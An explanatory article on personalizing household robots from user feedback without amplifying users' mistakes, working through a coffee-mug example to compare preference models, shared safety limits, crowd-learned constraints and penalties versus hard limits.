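# Personalizing household robots to individual users without amplifying their mistakes

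## How a robot learns one person's wishes and how a mistake grows

Personalizing a household robot means fitting its behavior to the person it works for. People differ in where they keep the plates and how close they will let a robot come to their belongings. A manufacturer cannot know these preferences in advance, so the robot has to learn them from the person's feedback, which may be an answer to a question, a correction or a complaint.

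One person gives little feedback, and some of it is wrong. A robot must use this feedback to avoid treating everybody alike, but if it follows the feedback closely, it also follows the errors. Amplification happens when a small error in feedback grows into large, frequent or lasting errors in behavior. The design problem is to adapt the robot to its user without amplifying the user's mistakes.

### Home robots in late 2026

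*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in February, found that only laundry folding and tidying came close to everyday use among the household chores it assessed, and that robots in general typically worked three to ten times more slowly than people. In September, the Californian company Figure published results from 30 homes that its humanoid robots had not entered before. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and they finished the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A trial counted as a failure if a person intervened even once for safety (腾讯科技, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*). Commercial offerings rely more on human help. The robot maker 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid that "works autonomously by default", according to the company's *NEO*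 page. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a company employee to guide it remotely. 1X planned deliveries by December 2026 but in August had not specified which functions would run without human help (OODA Loop, *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*). In San Francisco, Tau Robotics sends out cleaning humanoids that a human operator and an AI system control jointly, its chief executive says in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid until late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

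Few household robots learn much from their owners yet. In a survey of the field, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) found that developers typically train a humanoid's models before deployment and then freeze them. 1X advertises a memory that retains information about the owner, but a robot can remember a name or a schedule without changing how it carries a cup. The Shenzhen robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan, quoted by 苏 (2026) in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, says it is impossible to build each household its own system from scratch and emphasizes adapting quickly to new tasks. Remote operation also complicates collecting feedback now, since a complaint about a badly carried cup may concern the operator's habits rather than the robot's.

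### Scoring a trip with a mug

A robot carrying a full mug of coffee across a desk must decide how far to stay from an open laptop. It can pass right beside the laptop or up to 40 centimeters away, where the desk ends.

A trajectory is a recorded or planned stretch of robot behavior, in this case one trip with the mug. To compare trajectories, the robot needs numbers that describe them, called features. The two features that matter on this desk are the clearance from the laptop and the time the trip takes. A reward function turns the features into a single score, in the simplest case by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The robot plans or learns so as to get a high score. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action.

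Suppose each extra centimeter of clearance is worth 1.1 points to the user, and the longer detour costs 1.0 point in time. A trip with a clearance of d centimeters then scores

R(d) = 1.1·d − 1.0·d = 0.1·d

so that a trip at 30 centimeters scores 3 points and a trip at 20 centimeters scores 2. These numbers are invented and the unit is arbitrary. Only comparisons between trips mean anything.

The robot cannot look up the 1.1, and most users could not state it, but they can watch two trips and pick the better one. That choice is a preference label, as is a rating of "good" or "bad" for a single trip. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe the usual procedure in two phases. The developer first fits a reward function to people's labels, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training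 by trial and error, to find a policy that scores highly on the fitted function, which is only an estimate of the user's actual wishes.

### From choices to rewards

Fitting a reward function to labels takes an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives the chance that a user picks option A over option B from the difference in their rewards:

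P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

Poddar and colleagues write the formula without β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. Roboticists often call β the rationality parameter, and it controls how reliably choices follow rewards. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to pick either trip, and when β is large the user picks the higher-scoring trip almost every time. The table applies the formula to the user with the mug, for whom the wider trip is always better.

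| Clearances on offer | Difference in reward | Picks the wider trip, β = 3 | Picks the wider trip, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm or 0 cm | 4.0 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 30 cm or 20 cm | 1.0 | 95% | 57% |
| 1 cm or 0 cm | 0.1 | 57% | 51% |

In the middle row, the difference in reward is the same for both users. Over twenty such questions, the user with β = 3 gives about one wrong answer and the user with β = 0.3 gives eight or nine.

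Because β multiplies the difference in reward, labels alone cannot separate how much a person cares from how carefully they answer. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly produces the same data as someone who cares a little and answers attentively. Poddar and colleagues warn that reward functions learned for different users can therefore have very different scales, which makes it harder to train one policy to serve them all.

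So the designer has to assume a β, or estimate it from something besides a handful of choices, and the assumption matters. Let the robot begin by thinking it equally likely that the user values a centimeter at 1.1 or at 0.9. It shows the 30-centimeter trip and the 20-centimeter trip, and the user picks the nearer one. If the robot assumes β = 3, it now puts 95% on the value 0.9. If it assumes β = 0.3, it puts 57% there. One tap of a finger has either nearly settled the question or barely touched it. (A robot can also start from what other users wanted, so that a single answer moves it less.)

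### Why a user might pick the nearer trip

Most people presumably want coffee kept away from their laptop, so a label favoring the trip that passes closer to it is surprising. Such a label could have quite different causes.

One user has a bad shoulder and cannot reach across the desk, so they cannot take a mug from the gripper when it arrives by the wide route. Their preference against that route is unusual but correct, and the robot should act on it. In another home, a user taps the wrong clip because a child is pulling at their sleeve. This is a random error, which would probably not recur if the robot asked again. In a third home, a user watches the clips on a phone, and the camera was placed so low that the near trip looks like the far one. This user picks the wrong clip every time. Such a repeated error is a systematic mistake, caused here by misunderstanding what the robot is showing.

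The robot receives the same label from all three users. Asking again will usually expose the slip, and researchers can measure how often people contradict themselves this way. But asking again doesn't distinguish the user with the bad shoulder from the user with the bad camera angle, because both repeat their first answer.

The Bradley–Terry model makes this worse because it treats every label as an independent draw, which allows for occasional slips but not for a mistake with a lasting cause. Poddar and colleagues make the related point that the model accounts for some random noise but not for hidden circumstances that make people's preferences diverge. At an assumed β of 3, five identical answers from the user with the misleading clips move the odds in favor of 0.9 from even to about three million to one, so the robot becomes more confident without becoming more correct.

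### Amplification by optimization

With the true weight of 1.1, each extra centimeter gains the user 0.1 points, so the robot should keep the full 40 centimeters. If it estimates the weight as 0.9, each extra centimeter seems to lose 0.1 points, so it keeps no distance. An 18% error in one weight moves the mug across the whole available width of the desk.

This can happen even when the robot is only modestly confident. The robot that assigned only 57% probability to the value 0.9 has an average estimate of about 0.985. That is still below 1.0, so a planner that maximizes the expected score will move the mug along the edge of the laptop. Uncertainty helps only if the planner acts on it, such as by asking another question first.

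Part of the problem is that the reward rises linearly with clearance. It seems more realistic that the thirtieth centimeter matters less than the third. If w is the user's weight and an extra centimeter at distance d adds 20·w/d points, the robot widens its path until that gain falls to the 1.0 point it loses in extra time. This happens at 22 centimeters if w is 1.1 and at 18 centimeters if w is 0.9, so the same error in the estimate now moves the mug by 4 centimeters instead of 40. How sharply a robot reacts to a wrong label therefore depends partly on the shape of the reward function, which the designer chooses.

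In the straight-line case, the jump to zero lowers the user's own reward by 4 points a trip. The loss is small because the user was close to indifferent, which is also why a small error could cause the jump. An error of 0.2 in the weight can reduce this user's reward by at most 0.2 × 40 = 8 points on one trip. These figures are reassuring only if the reward function reflects what the user wants. Somebody who judges ten-second clips may well not have allowed for a rare spill into the keyboard, in which case the 1.1 was too low to begin with.

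A planner choosing among many options also tends to pick ones whose scores are too high. Suppose it compares 100 equally good routes, and each estimated score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the route with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Comparing more routes without improving the estimates makes this overestimate larger.

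### Amplification by repetition

A human helper may carry a mug too close just once, but a robot that learns a policy from a wrong label repeats the mistake on every trip. At three mugs a day, one wrong tap during setup leads to 1,095 close passes in a year, and a loss of 4 points per pass adds up to 4,380.

Rare accidents add up in the same way. If one close pass in 2,000 ends in a spill on the laptop, a week of close passes will almost certainly go well, but the chance of at least one spill over the year is about 42%. The user and the robot would probably not learn of the danger from the first hundred trips.

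Repetition also has a benefit, because a visible daily mistake gives the user a daily chance to object, and many users will. The errors that last are the ones people tolerate, do not notice, or do not know they can change.

### Amplification by the robot's own choices

Once the robot carries the mug close to the laptop, it records only close passes, and the user sees only close passes. Any comparison it draws from daily life will be between similar trips, such as one at 0 centimeters and one at 1 centimeter. These trips differ so little that even the careful user, with β = 3, picks the better one only 57% of the time (bottom row of the table).

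We can measure the evidence in a label by how far it shifts the odds, on average, between the estimates 1.1 and 0.9. By this measure, one answer from the careful user comparing 30 with 20 centimeters provides as much evidence as about 61 answers comparing 1 with 0. The robot could correct itself quickly with the right comparison, but its own policy no longer produces that comparison.

The problem gets worse if the designer lets the robot learn from implicit feedback, meaning preferences inferred from what users do rather than what they say when asked. A user who drinks the coffee without comment may be content, busy, or resigned. A robot that counts each morning without comment as approval will grow more confident in a distance the user never chose, and over months the data can become self-confirming.

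### The opposite risk

A robot could pay less attention to individuals and learn a single reward function from everybody. Random errors would largely cancel in so much data, but the robot would serve people less well if their needs differ from the average.

Suppose nine of ten users gain 0.1 points from each extra centimeter, as before. The tenth has the bad shoulder and loses 2 points with each centimeter, because the mug ends up further out of reach. All ten compare the 30-centimeter trip with the 20-centimeter trip, again with β = 3. About 86% of the pooled labels favor the wider trip, so the fitted reward function does too, and the robot keeps the full 40 centimeters in every home. The tenth user's need is twenty times as strong as anyone else's preference, but that user provides only a tenth of the labels.

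Poddar and colleagues cite earlier work that also shows that a learned reward function leaves out a minority's preferences when the majority weakly prefers an outcome that badly harms the minority. Their example for robots is putting away dishes. Each kitchen has its own order, and an average of several kitchens may match none of them. In their experiments, policies trained on averaged rewards failed the task by the standards of every group whose preferences were averaged.

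In the desk example, the user lost 4 points a trip because the robot misread their wishes. The user with the bad shoulder loses 80 points a trip, even though their robot is right about the average.

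## Fixing the safety limits that no single user can change

A user may label the route close to the laptop as better by mistake, or because a bad shoulder makes it the right route for them. Telling these cases apart requires more evidence, which may take weeks to collect. In the meantime, a designer can limit the harm from a wrong label by fixing parts of the robot's behavior so that no label can change them.

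A restriction of this kind is a shared safety limit. It holds for every user, and personal feedback cannot loosen it. On the desk, the limit will be a minimum clearance of 15 centimeters between a full mug and an open laptop. (This number is invented too. An engineer would base it on how far coffee splashes when the arm jerks.) If personal feedback leads the robot to prefer a clearance of p centimeters, it keeps a clearance of

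d = max(15, p)

For the user whose weight the robot misread as 0.9, p is 0, so the mug now passes at 15 centimeters and the loss falls from 4 points a trip to 2.5. The larger benefit is avoiding the rare spill, which those points don't count. The robot no longer makes the close passes that had a 42% chance of causing a spill on the laptop within a year. With the curved reward function, the robot would choose 22 or 18 centimeters anyway, so the limit would change nothing.

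This protection makes the user with the bad shoulder worse off. They lose 2 points for each centimeter, so the limit takes away 30 points on every trip.

### Sorting the objective

The designer has to go through the objective piece by piece and decide how much say a user gets over each.

| What a user may do | Mug example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set it freely | Which way the handle faces, whether the robot speaks | A wrong setting annoys the user, who can see it and change it |
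| Only tighten it | Clearance from the laptop, from 15 cm upward | More clearance protects the laptop, and less may ruin it |
| Leave it alone | How the arm reacts when it touches a person | Neither a more nor a less sensitive setting is always safer |

Clearance belongs in the middle row because a spill is damaging, hard to undo and too rare for users to learn about from experience. But a user who wants more than the minimum clearance endangers nobody, so the robot can comply. Making the robot more sensitive to contact with people, however, doesn't always make it safer, because an arm that halts at the lightest brush of a sleeve may stop with hot coffee over someone's lap.

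Even a setting that users may only tighten needs a maximum. If the robot has to keep a mug 40 centimeters from the laptop, it carries the mug along the edge of the desk, where a passing elbow can hit it. The designer should therefore check what the robot moves toward as it moves away from the laptop.

The limit also has to hold for the mug's actual path, which differs a little from the planned one. If the closest approach varies around the plan with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, a plan for exactly 15 centimeters breaks the limit on half of all trips. Planning for 18 centimeters reduces this to about 0.13%, or one or two trips a year.

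The designer probably can't rely on the AI model that plans the robot's chores to separate fixed limits from personal preferences. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes. In each scene, the model chose among several plausible actions that served different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. By default, the models favored safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they tended to neglect privacy. When a prompt told them to put a conflicting value first, they chose a wrong action 80% of the time on average. Prompts are therefore an unreliable way to set either limits or preferences. The models' neglect of privacy also suggests that their defaults would leave out restrictions many households want,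 such as keeping the robot's camera out of the bathroom.

### Several people in one home

So far, the user has been whoever gives the labels. But the laptop may belong to someone else, in which case the coffee drinker benefits from a shorter route while the laptop's owner bears the risk. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which ownership restricts what a robot may do with a person's belongings. The same idea suggests that anyone may ask for more clearance, but only the person who asked or the object's owner may withdraw the request. If a flatmate wants 25 centimeters of clearance around their laptop, the robot must keep at least that distance when carrying anyone's coffee.

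The following division seems workable, though there appears to be little research on which settings children or guests should control.

| Person | Their own deliveries | Clearance around objects | How long a request lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult resident | Sets preferences freely | May tighten it, and may relax their own requests or those about their own belongings, down to 15 cm | Until someone entitled to do so changes it |
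| Child | Chooses among harmless options, such as which cup | May tighten it or stop the robot | Until an adult reviews it, at most a day |
| Guest | Gets the robot's general settings | May tighten it around their own belongings | Until the visit ends |

The time limits matter because even making a safety limit stricter can cause problems. If a child asks the robot to keep half a meter away from a toy on the desk, every route for the mug is blocked, and without a time limit the robot would follow that request forever.

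Children may also need stricter limits. In *Who Owns The Robot?*, a 2025 study of robots meant to support wellbeing, community participants singled out children when discussing physical safety, partly because a child might damage the robot. In the mug example, a designer might forbid the robot to carry hot drinks above a small child.

Any such division requires the robot to recognize who is speaking. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, give each user a key, such as a password or a face. The key changes the calculations in the robot's neural network so that the robot behaves as that user prefers. With a wrong key or none, the robot falls back on its general policy. They designed this for privacy, but the fallback also suits a guest, or a child whose voice the robot does not recognize. However, the fallback is only as safe as the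 general policy, and a child who knows a parent's password gets the parent's settings. This is another reason that no key should be able to change the 15-centimeter limit.

People will also disagree in the middle of a task. *COMMET*, a 2025 system, handles interruptions in which another person tries to command a robot that is already working. It uses a language model to predict, from five past cases, which solution the user would prefer. That may be a reasonable way to decide whether a guest's request for tea can interrupt the owner's coffee, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the guest can have the robot carry the mug closer to the laptop.

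Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, weigh competing wishes explicitly. In their case study, a robot gives an older adult tests of physical frailty while a caregiver and the care recipient hold conflicting preferences, for instance about repeating a test. Each reason for or against an option gets a score between 0 and 1. The robot adds the scores in favor of an option and subtracts the scores against it to get a balance E. An option that starts at 0.5 then ends at

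0.5 ± 0.5·E² / (1 + E²)

with a plus sign if E is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. A detected risk of falling enters the sum as one more reason.

In an invented example, the risk scores 0.9 against repeating the test, while the caregiver's two reasons for repeating it score 0.8 and 0.7. The balance in favor of repeating is 0.6, so repeating ends at 0.63 and stopping at 0.37, and the robot repeats the test despite the risk. Civit and colleagues list it as a virtue of their formula that enough reasons can push an option close to 0 or 1 whatever its starting score. This is sensible when people are arguing about preferences, but no number of reasons should override a safety limit. The robot should therefore remove the unsafe options first and let people argue about the rest.

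### Limits that engineers write

Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, build a robot's decisions in this order. Their method treats each decision as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of a list of things to choose and a list of yes-or-no tests that the choices must pass. For a robot that feeds people, the choices include where to put the plate, how to hold the arm, which sauce to use and what signal shows that the person is ready for a bite. The tests rule out collisions and positions the arm cannot reach. For the mug, the method would work like this:

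1. The user asks for coffee, and code written by the engineers generates the problem. The robot must choose a clearance d, and the fixed tests require that d is at least 15 centimeters and that the arm hits nothing. Every clearance from 15 to 40 centimeters passes.
2. The robot adds personal tests that it has learned from this user's feedback. If the user can take the mug only at clearances of up to 30 centimeters, the range from 15 to 30 remains.
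3. The robot searches the remaining solutions. It starts from one candidate, changes a few values at random and repeats this until a candidate passes every test. If it finds none, it uses a fallback.
4. When the robot has permission to explore, it sets the personal tests aside but keeps the fixed ones. Among the options that pass, it picks the one whose outcome it is least sure of.

The exploration step uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a yes and a no are equally likely. Suppose the robot's estimate is that the user's reach ends between 15 and 40 centimeters, with every value equally likely. The robot first tries 27.5 centimeters, where the handover has an estimated 50% chance of working. If the user can take the mug, the next trial is at 33.75 centimeters, and each further trial halves the remaining range. The robot never tries 10 centimeters, regardless of how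 informative that trial might be.

The personal tests can take several forms. For reach, Silver and colleagues learn a lower and an upper bound on a distance. For tastes, a language model writes a short summary of the user's answers and judges new options against it. A wrong answer can distort either kind of test, but the robot still chooses only among solutions that have already passed the fixed tests.

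Silver and colleagues compared the method with four alternatives in three simulations, running each ten times with different random seeds. One alternative never personalized, one ignored the personal tests while exploring, one always obeyed them, and one switched at random between ignoring and obeying them. In the cooking simulation, the robot had to learn how much of each ingredient a user liked and at what temperature. In the cleaning simulation, a robot arm on wheels could dust seven surfaces, but the user wanted only two of them dusted. In the third, the robot handed books to a person in bed without being told the person's tastes or range of motion. The new method learned faster and satisfied the simulated users better in all three settings. In the book simulation, the robot that always obeyed its personal tests got stuck on the first book and handover position that worked, a problem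 shared by the mug robot that records only close passes.

All the alternatives had the same fixed tests, so the simulations measure how well a robot learns within its limits, not how much harm those limits prevent.

The method's online user study had 60 participants, aged 19 to 68. Each went through five meals that differed in food, table and company. Before every meal, participants compared a personalized set of choices with a general one on a five-point scale, then gave feedback on sauces, signals, conversation and whether the robot's arm would block their view. They preferred the personalized set at every meal after the first (p < 0.005). The 60 people gave 29 different sequences of sauce choices over the five meals. Only 13 had ever been fed as adults, and nobody received any food in the online study, so the results concern preferences and not safety. One participant later had the fifth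 meal with a real robot. When the researchers added a drink to the table, the robot moved both the plate and the drink to keep the person's view clear.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's safety depends on how engineers write the code that generates its constraints. The method assumes that these constraints are correct. If an engineer writes the 15-centimeter test for laptops but forgets tablets, the robot may carry coffee right past a tablet and still pass every test it runs.

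### Limits learned from many users

Most people would object to coffee beside a tablet, so their labels might reveal a restriction that the engineers forgot. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract such restrictions from the labels of many people who want different things. They assume that every person's reward has two parts:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

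Here s is the situation, a is the robot's action, and z stands for what this person wants. The shared part does not depend on z. It is −K when the action is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so K measures how much people mind an unsafe action.

If K is large enough, everybody prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, whatever else they want. Lin and Brown prove that this holds if

K > 2L · max|r_user|

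where L is the number of steps in a trajectory. Take a trip of L = 50 steps on which the personal reward lies between −1 and 1 at each step. The most attractive unsafe trip can collect at most 50 personal points, and the least attractive safe trip at worst −50. The gap between them is 100, and a single unsafe step costs K. If K is above 100, even this unsafe trip loses to this safe one. Given unlimited labels, a single reward function fitted to the whole crowd will then also score every safe trip above every unsafe one.

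The designer cannot choose this K, because it describes the people who give the labels. The user with the bad shoulder gives a trip at 0 centimeters 30 points more than one at 15 centimeters. If breaking the limit lowers their score by less than 30 points, they will label the unsafe trip as better than any safe one, and the proof's assumption that users are unanimous will fail.

Lin and Brown set K = 10 for the simulated people in their experiments, because a larger penalty made it harder for the simulated robots to explore. In one task, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding hazardous areas. The labels compared stretches of 16 steps, and the personal reward was 0 or 1 at each step, so the formula requires a K above 32. Because these rewards are never negative, a K above 16 would be enough, but 10 is still too small. The proof therefore does not cover this experiment, though the method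 could still work without it.

An obvious way to use the crowd's reward function is to add it to the reward for a new task:

r_combined = (1 − ω) · r_new + ω · r_crowd

However, the crowd's function contains tastes as well as safety. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the fitted function ranks every trajectory as that group does. For five trajectories, any share above 80% is enough. If one of two households sends ten times as many labels as the other, it supplies 91%.

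Suppose that household prefers the robot to stay 40 centimeters from the laptop, and the new task is to bring medicine quickly by the shortest safe route, which passes 15 centimeters from it. If ω is small, the robot favors speed and passes right beside the laptop. If ω is large, it takes the wide route, because the fitted function rewards the household's preference for extra distance along with safety. An intermediate weight may work for this task, but the designer would need a separate measure of safety to find it, and the next task may need a different weight.

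Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviors instead of rewards. They use variational preference learning to infer a user latent from each person's labels, then train a policy to act on each latent and freeze these policies. For a new task, a higher-level policy learns from that task's reward alone which frozen policy to follow at each step. The robot will stay away from the laptop during the new task if every frozen policy always does.

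The table shows results over six simulated tasks, along with those for the task with hazardous areas, which most resembles carrying a mug. A task reward of 0 matches random behavior, and 1 matches a method that receives the true safety signal. A cost of 1 is the amount of unsafe behavior after training on the task reward alone.

| Method | Reward, six tasks | Cost, six tasks | Reward, hazard task | Cost, hazard task |
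|---|---|---|---|---|
| True safety signal supplied | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.038 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.000 |
| Crowd labels about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.024 |
| Rewards added, ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.101 |
| Combined behaviors, Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.166 |
| Combined behaviors, Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.069 |

(Safe-VPL fits a reward function for each latent and then trains the policies on it. Safe-CPL learns the policies directly from the labels.)

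Both versions remove most of the unsafe behavior on average. On the hazard task, though, Safe-VPL took more unsafe steps than simply adding the rewards did. It averaged 0.4 unsafe steps per run, compared with 2.2 for training on the task reward alone. A robot that averaged 0.4 unsafe steps per trip and made three trips a day would take about one unsafe step daily, which is too many for a limit that is supposed to hold on every trip.

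Asking the crowd about safety alone was the simplest method in the table that produced good results. A manufacturer that can collect these safety-only labels may not need to separate safety from taste afterward.

Lin and Brown also tested what happens when one group supplies ten times more data than each of the others. With added rewards, averaged over ten values of ω, the task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and the cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. The combined behaviors lost at most 0.02 in task reward, and their costs rose from 0.02 to 0.03 for Safe-VPL and to 0.04 for Safe-CPL.

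Randomly flipping more of the labels made the robots less safe but left their task performance largely the same. A robot would still deliver the mug on time, so a test that only counted deliveries would not reveal that the safety limit had weakened.

Having fewer labels from each person also hurt safety much more than task performance. Lin and Brown explain that if a person compares only unsafe trips, the model may infer that the person likes the less unsafe one. Somebody who picks a pass at 5 centimeters over one at 0 has not approved of 5 centimeters, and the model needs a comparison of 5 with 20 from the same person to learn that.

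### A penalty or a hard limit

The −K in Lin and Brown's formula is a penalty, so a robot will accept it whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers who train neural networks should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, partly because there may be no penalty weight that produces the required result.

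In the mug example, each centimeter of clearance seems to lower the score by 0.1 points for the user whose weight the robot misread. If the designer adds a bonus of c points per centimeter, the mug still passes at 0 centimeters when c is below 0.1 and moves out to 40 when c is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1 all distances tie, so no value of c makes the robot choose 15. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a curved objective in which the required solution never even ties for the best score. Whatever the weight, the best-scoring result either breaks the requirement or overshoots it.

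A more careful rule penalizes only the shortfall below 15 centimeters. The table compares these rules for the misread user and for the user with the bad shoulder, who loses 2 points per centimeter.

| Rule | Clearance, misread user | Clearance, user with bad shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Bonus of 1 point per cm of clearance | 40 cm | 0 cm |
| Penalty of 1 point per cm short of 15 | 15 cm | 0 cm |
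| Penalty of 1 point times the squared shortfall | 14.95 cm | 14 cm |
| Hard limit | 15 cm | 15 cm |

The penalty of 1 point per missing centimeter works for the misread user because they seem to gain only 0.1 points from each centimeter closer. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models, shows that under certain assumptions such a penalty gives the same answer as a hard limit if its weight exceeds the most that anyone could gain per unit of violation. For the user with the bad shoulder, the weight would have to exceed 2 points per centimeter. A designer who does not know the most that any user could gain per centimeter cannot know whether the penalty is large enough.

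If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, a small violation adds almost no penalty, so the robot always violates the limit slightly. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, a 2026 paper on image processing, reports the same pattern in practice. Even with a large squared penalty, many images missed the required threshold by a very small amount.

Ramirez and colleagues add two practical objections to fixed penalties. Finding the right weight takes trial and error. In one example, making half of a network's parameters zero took seven full training runs with a penalty, but only one with a method built for constraints. A penalty also makes the requirement harder to see. An assessor can check a 15-centimeter limit with a ruler, and changing it to 12 visibly relaxes the rule. Lowering a penalty weight from 1.0 to 0.8 may relax it just as much but looks like routine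 tuning.

They do not object to penalties for things people are willing to trade, such as a few seconds of waiting or motor noise. They also concede that a network that satisfies a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. For the mug, applying the limit when the robot plans each trip is therefore safer. The robot would reject any route that comes within 15 centimeters of the laptop, whatever the learned reward function prefers. This check can still fail if the camera mistakes the laptop for a tray, but no label can weaken it as long as later learning cannot rewrite it. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing humanoids that keep learning after release have no explicit safeguard against losing abilities that safety depends on.

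### Do people agree about safety?

Lin and Brown generated all their labels from formulas that gave everyone the same safety rule, and they call it an open question whether real people's labels have this structure. They expect a larger crowd to be more likely to include people with different standards.

Some evidence suggests that people can agree on whether a robot has broken a given rule. In *SafeStage* (2026), reviewers watched 240 videos of simulated robots handling objects, each with a written safety requirement, and judged whether the robot had met it. An automatic checker flagged almost 99% of the violations that the reviewers saw, and about 96% of its warnings matched their judgment. But the reviewers did not choose the requirements. Small clearance violations may also be hard to see on video, according to the paper, which could make a 15-centimeter limit difficult to learn from clips.

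People's own safety standards may differ more. *Robots in the City* (2026) asked 25 people how safe they would feel around robots on a street, and 15 explained what mattered most to them. One worried that a robot would block a narrow road, others worried that it would malfunction or move unpredictably, and several found humanoids more unsettling than delivery robots. The group was small and the questions were about streets, so this is only weak evidence about household robots.

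Disagreement about how much danger to tolerate is enough to cause problems. Lin and Brown consider people who dislike the same danger but tolerate different amounts of it. These people agree only on the most tolerant person's limit. If three users want at least 20, 15 and 5 centimeters between coffee and a laptop, their shared limit is 5 centimeters.

A manufacturer could test the assumption by offering people a choice between a safe trip and an unsafe one that suits them better. The sample would have to be large. If none of 60 people chose the unsafe trip, up to 5% of the population might still do so, at 95% confidence. With 300 people and no exceptions, that upper limit falls to 1%. The crowd seems most useful for identifying other objects that need protection, such as tablets, while the safe distance should be set by measuring how far coffee splashes.

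### When a limit shuts somebody out

A measured limit can still be wrong for a particular person. Suppose the user with the bad shoulder can take the mug only if it passes within 10 centimeters of the laptop. A robot that tries only distances between 15 and 40 centimeters will record repeated failed handovers and never learn that 10 would have worked. Among labels from many people who otherwise agree, this user's choices look like noise, and a developer who cleans the data may delete them.

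The usual fallback, dropping the personal tests and planning again, makes matters worse. Silver and colleagues ran a version of their cooking simulation in which the robot often lacked the ingredients to satisfy the user's preferences. With the fallback, it served a meal every time but met the preferences only 21% of the time. Without it, the robot served a meal in 31% of the tasks, almost always to the user's taste. An imperfect dinner is usually better than none, but if the robot drops the personal test for the user with the bad shoulder, it delivers coffee they cannot reach and records a success. The designer should therefore treat a person's reach as a requirement of the task, not a preference the robot may give up.

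This user has a strong case against the limit. A close pass is worth 30 points to them and carries a one in 2,000 risk of a spill. Even if the limit removed that risk entirely, it would benefit them only if a spill were worse than losing 60,000 points, the equivalent of 2,000 trips at the wrong distance. An adult may reasonably take that risk with their own laptop. But the coffee may also burn someone, the laptop may belong to a flatmate, and the robot would effectively have no limit if it relaxed it for anyone who insisted.

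Often the robot can avoid the choice by changing something else. It can ask the user to close or move the laptop, approach from the other side, or use a mug with a lid. The designer can write some of these changes into the rule. If a spill-proof lid makes 5 centimeters as safe as 15 with an open mug, the limit can be 5 centimeters for every mug with such a lid, in every home. The user with the bad shoulder then gets their coffee without personal feedback loosening any limit.

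Where no such change helps, someone with the authority should be able to grant an exception, for example the manufacturer together with an occupational therapist who has seen the user and the desk. (The law may require this kind of accommodation, as covered under testing and release.) The exception should be based on something other than labels, such as a measurement of the user's reach, because the user with the misleading clips would ask for the close route just as consistently.

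## Telling an unusual preference from a mistake

An occupational therapist can measure how far a user reaches, but users will give most odd labels when no therapist is present. The robot then has to judge, mainly from the user's own answers, whether a user who picks the nearer trip wants it or made a mistake. A sensible first step is to check how often people contradict themselves.

### Film ratings and the magic barrier

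Since at least 1995, researchers have studied this problem in film recommenders, which predict how a person will rate a film from their earlier ratings. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues, 2021) describes an early re-rating study in which 40% of users gave ratings inconsistent with their previous ones. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) reports a larger study on the film site Moviepilot, in which 306 users gave 6,299 second ratings to films they had already rated, on a scale from 0 to 10.

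Such data set a limit on accuracy. Said and Bellogín treat each rating as the user's average rating for that film plus an error. A perfect recommender would know every average, but it would still miss each rating by the error. Its typical miss is therefore

B = √(average variance of the errors)

and this floor is called the magic barrier. If people's ratings of the same film scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point, the barrier is 1 point. A recommender that scores below the barrier on some set of ratings has probably fitted the noise in them.

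To estimate the barrier, Said and Bellogín compare each pair of ratings with the pair's mean. If a user gives a film 7 and later 8, the mean is 7.5 and each rating is off by 0.5, so the estimated variance is 0.25. With only two ratings, this calculation gives half the true variance on average, because the mean is calculated from the same two ratings. The estimated barrier is therefore too low by a factor of about 1.4.

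In the model, a user's errors average out to zero, so the user's average answer counts as the truth. A robot that reached the magic barrier would predict its user's answers as well as possible, including those caused by a badly placed camera. A real change of taste is also treated as noise. Al Jurdi and colleagues object that the researchers who coined the term "magic barrier" were criticizing how people evaluate recommenders and never showed that removing noise improves recommendations.

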